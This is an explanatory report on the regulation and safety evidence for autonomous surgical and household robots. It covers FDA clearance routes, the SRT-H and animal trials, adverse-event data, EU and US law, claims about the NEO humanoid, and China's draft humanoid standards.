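In 1993, a robot that positioned a surgeon's camera became the first surgical robot cleared through the 510(k) route, as a moderate-risk Class II device. Later robots followed this precedent. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 44 used the 510(k) route and five used the De Novo route. Only 19 had accompanying clinical data.

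The 510(k) route allows new technology as long as it does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This works fairly well for a robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements, because laboratory tests can show whether a new robot follows them as accurately as the older one. If the new robot decides where to cut, the older robot's record provides little evidence of how good those decisions will be, because a surgeon decided where the older robot cut.

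Autonomy can also increase in small steps. The FDA might clear a robot that holds a camera, then one whose camera follows the scissors, then one that marks where to cut, and finally one that cuts along the mark when the surgeon presses a button. Each resembles its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, but the last is very different from the first. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep". The FDA can stop it by rejecting the comparison or asking for clinical data, but someone has to look further back than the latest predicate.

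Some specialists expect the FDA to require premarket approval for highly autonomous surgical robots. This would provide better evidence, but Lee and colleagues warn that the cost could keep smaller companies out. It might also be unclear whether such a robot was practising medicine, which the FDA does not generally regulate.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Lee and colleagues sorted the 49 robots using a five-level scale. The table's descriptions of Levels 4 and 5 follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026.

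| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon agrees | 3 | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 | – |
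| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 | – |

The more autonomous robots were more likely to have clinical data, which is reassuring, but there were only seven of them. Of the three at Level 3, one mills bone for joint implants, one takes prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles. This degree of autonomy is not new, since two of the three first received clearance in 2011.

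The count ends in December 2023 and is out of date. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* presents its percentages as current and describes Level 3 robots as capable of suturing, though none of the three is designed to suture. A reviewer should look up the clearance for the particular robot and software version instead of relying on such summaries.

The levels are also inconsistent between papers. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at Level 4, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, which Lee's scale does not have. The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 takes a more useful approach. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, it is based on identifying who or what generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. With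 a bone-milling robot, software generates the plan and the robot executes it, while the surgeon approves the plan and watches. A reviewer can then see which decisions need evidence about the software and which need evidence about the surgeon.

Official documents may not mention every learned function. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose FDA records mentioned machine learning, and three more whose makers advertised it but whose FDA summaries did not mention it. The advertising may have exaggerated, or the summaries may have left something out. Lee and colleagues did not investigate which, so a hospital should ask before buying.

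### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

Soft tissue is more difficult for a robot to operate on than bone because it changes shape when touched. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The robot had to place three clips on each of two tubes, normally the bile duct and artery serving the gallbladder, and then cut both. The team divided this work into 17 tasks.

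SRT-H has two learned parts. A high-level network takes camera images and outputs an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A low-level network turns the instruction and images into movements. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which include more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operators deliberately began with a badly placed instrument and showed how to recover.

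The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders not used in its training. It also corrected some of its own mistakes. In one video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the high-level network redirects it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports that the network chose the right correction 70% of the time. People still loaded clips and changed tools, and in a preliminary comparison the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

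Eight successes in eight attempts are impressive, but they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. If surgeons seriously injured the main bile duct in three of every 1,000 operations, the robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it did no worse.

The task was also narrower than some reports suggested. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* described "eight separate gallbladder removal surgeries", but Kim and colleagues claimed only "step-level autonomy". For the training data, people first dissected the tissue to expose the two tubes, and a third robot arm held the organ still. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as a duct and artery that crossed. A regulator would need to know whether the team screened the eight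 test organs the same way, because unusual anatomy probably makes cutting the wrong tube more likely.

Simulation could provide more trials. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compared a one-camera version of SRT-H on a real robot and in a simulator, and found almost identical success rates across nine trials. In some simulated failures, the robot cut the wrong tube. But the researchers ran each simulated trial three times and counted it as a success if more than half of six ratings were favourable, so a trial could count as a success even if the robot cut the wrong tube in one of the three runs. This scoring may be acceptable for estimating average performance, but a safety reviewer should count every such error.

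Before anyone used SRT-H on a patient, a regulator would still need answers to several questions.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Does the robot recognise anatomy it cannot handle? | Trials with crossing or branching tubes, in which asking for help counts as a success |
| Can it cope with bleeding and breathing? | Operations on live animals |
| Can a surgeon take over in time? | Staged failures at awkward moments, such as halfway through a cut |
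| How often does it make a dangerous mistake? | Many more operations, with a record of each error and its type |
| Is the robot in the trial the one the team tested? | Fixed and identified versions of both networks |

Even good results on all of these would normally justify only a small, closely supervised human trial, which in the United States would need permission from the FDA and an ethics board. The takeover question may be the hardest. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* calls safe mid-task transfer of control unsolved.

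### Later trials on live animals

A September 2026 trial went further in one respect, by using live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They trained a network on these demonstrations and let it control two robot arms, with an electrical cutting instrument, in four other rabbits.

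The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, with 15 to 34 seconds of autonomous control in each. In the fourth, a safeguard stopped a robot arm at the handover because the arm's joints were in an awkward position, and the surgical team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

Yee and colleagues attribute the failure in the fourth case to the arm's controller rather than the learned network. That distinction helps engineers, but a reviewer judging the whole robot should still count the operation as incomplete. Three completed operations out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

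The surgeon positioned the instruments and pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation to the network, and the team did not claim full autonomy. The software meant to recognise the phase had matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. The cutting jaw was closed in every sample recorded while the current was on, but separate software allowed the current only when the jaw was closed. This result is therefore stronger evidence for the safeguard than for the network.

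As the team retrained more layers of the image-processing network, its average error on recorded demonstrations fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. If a maker had submitted only the error on recorded demonstrations, the most dangerous version would have looked best to a regulator.

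A robot's appearance can also mislead people about how autonomous it is. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder operations on live pigs in which humanoid robots held the instruments. A surgeon controlled the robots from a console, so they were less autonomous than a bone-milling robot, despite their human shape.

### What adverse-event reports can show

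Once surgical robots are in use, American regulators learn about many problems through the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period.

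The reports are a good source of hazards to investigate. In 1,557 of them, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient or the surgical field. Another 1,078 involved unintended operation, such as an instrument moving without a command. These events included 52 injuries and two deaths. A reviewer can check whether a new robot's hazard analysis covers both kinds of event.

As with reports of robotaxi crashes, the totals do not give a failure rate. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* gives under-reporting, inaccuracies and missing information about how often people use each device as reasons. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the malfunction reports by the number of procedures and got 0.46%, while hospitals that published their own counts found an average of about 3%. The totals can also be too high, because if a hospital, a distributor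 and a manufacturer all report the same event, the files contain three records of it, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

Trends in incident reports are also unreliable. Reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after mid-2012, around the time the manufacturer changed its reporting practice. A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm. Of the 86 deaths that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, the reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for almost a third.

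For autonomous robots, an investigator would also need to know whether the surgeon or the software was in control. MAUDE's public fields include the device's operator and model number, but no separate field for its level of autonomy or software version. The FDA scheduled a new system to replace MAUDE in May 2026.

### Medical devices under the EU's AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires a notified body to assess most surgical robots. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will also apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Unlike machinery, medical devices remain directly subject to these requirements.

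A surgical robot normally needs third-party assessment, so a learned planner that guides its scalpel would very probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The corridor robot may not need that assessment, so its planner, like the factory humanoid's, could fall outside the Act's main requirements. Those requirements could therefore apply to only one of two robots in the same hospital, even if both use similar learned planners.

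By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify any AI Act duties that makers of medical devices need not meet because other EU law gives equal or better protection. These exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection.

If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital buying a new surgical robot in 2030 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale.

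Assessors may also be scarce. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but only for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the requirements take effect, so the bodies will need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue.

### Who is responsible for the hospital's own checks

Approval of a robot does not establish that a particular hospital uses it safely. The hospital has to decide who may operate the robot, train them, maintain the machine and check it before use. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA's approach makes surgeons entirely responsible for the safety of procedures in which they directly control the robot. That is harder to justify when software makes some of the decisions, and they note that it is unclear who should ensure that a learned model continues to perform well. The manufacturer can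 more easily detect a decline across many hospitals, but only the hospital can see how the robot performs with its own patients and staff.

Checking a robot before use is worthwhile. In the MAUDE study, staff discovered about one in nine reported malfunctions before the operation began. Common failings in serious accidents included inadequate checks, wrong cable connections and too little practice with emergencies. A hospital can correct all of these without access to the robot's software.

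American hospitals must report deaths related to a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. In the EU, the AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. The planned relief from overlapping duties does not cover these requirements, because they are in Article 26 and the relief covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25.

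Responsibility for the corridor robot is easier to overlook. The hospital has general duties to protect its staff, patients and visitors, but the laundry department may buy the robot without involving clinical staff. If the robot injures a patient, the medical device reporting rules do not normally apply, so other hospitals may never hear about it. The hospital should name someone to approve the robot's routes, test it around beds, drip stands and walking frames, record collisions, and repeat the relevant tests after each software update.

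## Robots in homes

A hospital can appoint someone to approve a robot's routes and test it around beds and drip stands. In a home, this job falls to the owner, who usually has no training and no access to the maker's risk assessment. No safety inspector visits. Toys get left on the stairs, and the owner decides from day to day what the robot should do. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article on household humanoids, notes that simulators poorly reproduce such variety, for example a cat asleep on a keyboard or cups moved to another cupboard the night before.

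Many assumptions that hold in a workplace also fail in a home. The storeroom robot's limits allowed only briefed adult workers near it, but a home may contain a toddler lying on the floor, a visitor who has never seen the robot and a dog that attacks it. The Care-O-bot proofs assumed a single resident in a house full of sensors, and few family homes are like that. An owner might also ask the robot to watch the baby for ten minutes, and it could stay within every limit on speed and force yet fail to help if the baby choked.

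Trials in a few homes are weak evidence about the rest. If a maker tests a robot in 50 randomly chosen homes and finds no serious problem, up to 6% of homes could still have one, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 customers, that is up to 600 homes. Longer testing in the same 50 homes would not reduce this figure much, because the problem may come from something those homes lack, such as a spiral staircase.

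### Which EU law applies

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. Recital 18 gives the example of washing machines with Wi-Fi, which count as radio equipment, as does a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. The Radio Equipment Directive requires the vacuum to be safe and to meet the safety aims of the Low Voltage Directive whatever its voltage, so a small battery does not exempt it. The manufacturer can assess whether the vacuum meets these requirements without involving a notified body.

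The European Commission's guide to the older machinery directive placed electric garden machinery, which would include robot mowers, outside the exclusion for household appliances. The same reading seems right for the new regulation, whose preamble says that makers should allow for consumers' lack of professional knowledge and experience.

| Robot | Main EU law on physical safety | Outside check of physical safety before sale |
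|---|---|---|
| Vacuum with Wi-Fi | Radio Equipment Directive | None required |
| Mower | Machinery Regulation | None, unless it has a learned safety function that counts as self-evolving |
| Household humanoid | Unsettled | Depends on which of the two laws applies |

A humanoid robot is hard to classify because the Machinery Regulation does not define "household appliance". A robot that folds laundry and wipes tables does the work of an appliance, and its maker sells it for domestic use. But unlike a washing machine, it has more than one function and can move around, even carrying a pan of hot oil across a room.

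Treating the humanoid as an appliance would have odd results. A factory humanoid may need assessment by a notified body if it has a learned person detector that triggers a stop. The same robot, sold for folding laundry, would not need it, even though toddlers might be nearby. It would also not have to stay within a "defined task and movement space". The Low Voltage Directive aims to protect against non-electrical dangers, but only those revealed by experience, and there is little experience with household humanoids.

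A narrow reading of the exclusion seems to suit the regulation's purpose better, since its preamble states that it should cover the safety risks of new digital technologies. The wording allows both readings. A cautious maker would meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements anyway.

The General Product Safety Regulation fills some gaps in more specific laws. It requires makers of consumer products to consider children and other vulnerable users and, where relevant, a product's ability to learn. It does not require an outside assessment before sale. Makers must report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone, but only once they know about them.

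Under separate security rules, internet-connected radio equipment has had to protect networks and personal data since August 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers since September 2026 to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, including the duty to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years after sale.

### The American approach

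In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission relies heavily on voluntary standards and generally acts after a product has gone on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it, normally within 24 hours, and the commission can then seek a recall. Kolhar observed in June 2026 that anyone with $14,000 could buy a humanoid robot that had been through no safety certification or standardised test.

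This system works fairly well for toasters, which do one thing and fail in similar ways in millions of kitchens. Household robots will do different things in different homes, so it may take longer for anyone to notice that several accidents have the same cause. An update could also replace the faulty software before an investigator examines it.

The commission estimates injuries from the records of about 100 hospital emergency departments, out of roughly 5,000 in the country. If a new robot sent 50 people a year to emergency departments, the sample would contain about one of them. The hospital might well record that case as a fall without mentioning the robot.

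### What ISO 13482 and UL 3300 test

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. Its 2014 edition covers hazards such as charging faults, instability, collisions, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. The standard also covers harm to pets and property where appropriate. Makers verify their protective measures through inspections, measurements and practical tests.

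Kolhar reports that the standard was updated in 2025 but predates foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that many new robots rely on. A reviewer should confirm the edition with ISO, because the same article dates the standard for balancing industrial robots to May 2025, but that standard was still in development in August 2026.

UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer models. It covers fire, electric shock, moving parts, stability and contact with people.

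Tests like these can establish that a robot does not tip over on a given slope, overheat while charging or hit a test object too hard, but not that a general-purpose planner will cope with tasks that owners invent. ISO 13482 requires makers to deal with wrong decisions by the robot, but a tester has to choose which decisions to provoke. A certificate based on tests of fetching cups would be poor evidence that the robot can safely help a child out of the bath.

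### NEO's safety claims

NEO is a household humanoid from 1X, a California company that began in Norway. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, with deliveries starting in the US in 2026 and in other markets in 2027. It also called NEO the safest humanoid on earth.

NEO was still on pre-order in July 2026, when The Next Web (2026) described its autonomy as a work in progress. Computerra's October article drew its evidence from journalists' demonstrations, although its headline said that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and reported the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes that year. A reviewer in late 2026 therefore had to rely mostly on specifications and demonstrations.

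The table lists the main safety claims, most of them from 1X's *NEO*, the product page.

| Claim | Could an outsider check it? | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) | Yes, with a scale | Little, though a full load of 55 pounds (25 kg) nearly doubles the moving weight |
| Soft body | Yes, by measuring the padding and the force of impacts | How well old or torn padding works |
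| No pinch points | Yes, by pressing a probe the size of a child's finger against each joint as it moves | Whether the hand could trap a finger against a door |
| Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250 | Yes, with an instrumented dummy head, once 1X states the test conditions | Injuries to eyes, necks and fingers |
| Does not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things | Partly, by asking it to | Objects and wordings that nobody tried |
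| "Safest" humanoid | No, unless rivals take the same tests | Whether the safest is safe enough |

The HIC figure is the most informative claim. The page gives only the abbreviation, which the repair site iFixit expands to Head Injury Criterion. To calculate it, the head's average acceleration, in units of gravity, is raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the duration in seconds, using whichever part of the impact gives the highest result. For example, 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives 0.015 × 49^2.5, or about 252. American car safety rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old, so a worst-case result below 250 would be reassuring.

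But 1X's page does not state what hit what, or how fast. It lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a top running speed of 6.2 and a hand speed of 8. At 30 kg, the robot carries about 29 joules of kinetic energy when walking and 575 when running at top speed. A hand moving at 8 metres per second covers 80 cm in a tenth of a second, which leaves almost no time to detect a child and stop. A reviewer should ask for the result at each speed, and whether a safety function enforces lower speeds in homes.

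Fortune (2025) reports that NEO sometimes falls over, so falls need their own test. Its low weight and padding should help, but an assessor would need to check this by dropping it onto a child-sized dummy, with and without a loaded laundry basket. Padding also does little against steady pressure. According to the page, NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), which takes a force of almost 700 newtons, so the assessor should also find out how hard it could press someone against a wall.

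A newer claim would be easier to check. 1X's *NEO's Hands*, from July 2026, describes hands whose joints are all "fully backdrivable", meaning that an outside push can move them. If so, a parent could free a trapped finger by pulling the robot's hand open. In a few minutes, an assessor could measure the force needed to open the hand, with the power on and off.

### Whose behaviour is under assessment

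In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal, NEO loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water. According to Fortune, a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every task. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do any task longer than about 30 seconds on its own.

1X is open about this arrangement, which it calls Expert Mode. Its product page describes an expert who can "remotely supervise" the robot, while Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes people who operate it directly. A reviewer needs to know which is happening. The robot's behaviour is partly evidence about its software if the employee only watches and occasionally corrects the planner, but it is mainly evidence about the employee's skill and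 the hardware if the employee moves the arms. Owners, who have had no training, can also pilot NEO from anywhere with an app and a headset.

A safety record can be badly distorted if it combines hours when employees control the robots with hours when software does. Suppose a fleet works 1,000 hours without injuring anyone, and employees control the robots for 900 of them. At 95% confidence, the full record supports an upper limit of one injury per 333 hours, but the software's own 100 hours support a limit of one per 33 hours. Even that limit may be too optimistic, because the employees probably did the hardest chores. The sessions they control also supply training data, so the software under review keeps changing.

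The robot therefore has to record who or what controlled each movement, and its safety limits have to apply to every operator. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. The forks show that "sharp" needs a definition. If these limits exist only in the robot's planning software, a remote operator could bypass them. An assessor could test for this by piloting the robot and trying to break each limit.

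The assessor should also test how the robot behaves when the connection is delayed or cut. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a walking NEO travels 28 cm before the operator can begin to react to what the cameras show. If the connection fails while the robot is carrying a glass over a child's head, the robot has to do something safe without help.

### Recordings, privacy and security

An investigator would like continuous video from a home robot, but a family has good reasons not to want any. BGR reports that a remote employee can see and hear what happens around NEO, and Computerra reports that early buyers must accept this. Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that the company can't improve the product without customers' data.

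1X has promised that its robot will not enter certain rooms and that people's faces will be blurred, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. AiNews adds that the owner must consent each time an employee connects, and that lights on the robot's head show when a session is under way. An assessor could test the consent step and the lights in an afternoon, but would need access to 1X's servers to find out who can watch the recordings later.

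The other safeguards have less obvious weaknesses. A robot that stays out of the bathroom may still film it through an open door. Blurring can also conflict with safety. If the operator's view blurs whole people, the operator may not notice a small hand on the edge of a drawer. If the robot stores only blurred images, an investigator can't replay what its network received before an accident.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep encrypted, unblurred video on the robot for a few days and release it only after someone reports an accident. The robot could keep less intimate data for longer, such as its speed, the forces on its joints and who was in control. Visitors and children still would not have agreed to any recording, so the robot should make it obvious when its cameras are on.

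Access to a robot's data after an accident depends on who was hurt. The EU's Data Act gives the user of a connected product a right to much of the data it generates. An injured visitor is not the user, so they may have to rely on data protection law or on court-ordered disclosure under product liability rules.

Security researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in consumer robots that could let strangers watch through the cameras or take control. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and ethics. Cybersecurity affects physical safety, because an attacker who can command the motors can hurt someone. A safety controller that nobody can change over the internet would limit the damage.

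The risk grows if the robot controls other devices. Koetsier describes a detached NEO head that finds and plays a film on request, and reports that 1X employees have connected such heads to their whole houses. The Cyber Resilience Act treats general-purpose smart-home assistants as "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessment if they don't follow suitable standards. NEO might fall into this category if its main function were to act as such an assistant. An outsider might then examine the security of its voice assistant, though the company didn't need an outside check of the strength of its arms.

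### China's humanoid standards

China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. In August 2026, its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). By late October, regulators had approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. On 2 December, the ministry proposed nine mandatory ones, including one on ethics.

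| Step | What an inspector could test | What would be hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| August draft plan | Nothing yet; later, whether a robot earns its capability grade again in a repeat test and carries a valid identifier | The effect of humanoids on society |
| October standards, on general rules, perception, planning, motion, task operation and simulation platforms | Whether the robot detects set objects, keeps its balance and completes set tasks, and whether simulated results match real ones | Whether it does as well in a cluttered flat |
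| December ethics proposal | Whether the off switch for emotional behaviour works, and whether data survive scrapping | Whether the robot makes people emotionally dependent |

The October standards should make robots easier to compare, but a high grade for capability is not evidence of safety, because a stronger and faster robot may earn a better grade and also do more harm. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the perception standard is only a recommendation, and that robot makers such as Unitree and UBTECH helped to write it. Makers know what is practical to measure, but they also benefit from tests their own robots already pass.

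The ethics proposal is at an earlier stage than some headlines suggest. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the ministry is asking for comments from 3 to 9 December on a plan to write the standard. Several of the October standards were at the same step in April 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025). At that pace, the ethics standard would be ready around the middle of 2028.

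Several of its intended requirements would be unusually easy to inspect. A robot would have to indicate continuously that it is a robot while switched on, get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and carry a unique code that nobody can alter. An inspector could ask for a hug without confirming it, try to change the code, and try to recover data from a scrapped machine.

The ban on encouraging emotional dependence is much harder to check, because dependence may take months to develop. An inspector could at least act out revealing situations, such as telling the robot that its user is going away for a week, and note whether it tries to make the user feel guilty. Such tests would not show how the robot affects a lonely person after a year of use.

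Remote operation complicates the identity rule. If a human operator can hear the user, constant reminders that the machine is a robot would be misleading. Gasgoo reports that a separate draft standard on teleoperation is open for comment. That standard would be a sensible place to require robots to disclose when a person is in control.

Recording and privacy also conflict in China's plans. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists data recording and sensitive personal data among the subjects of the other mandatory standards. The ethics standard would require robots to delete stored data within set time limits, so the drafters will need to state which records a robot must keep once someone reports an accident.
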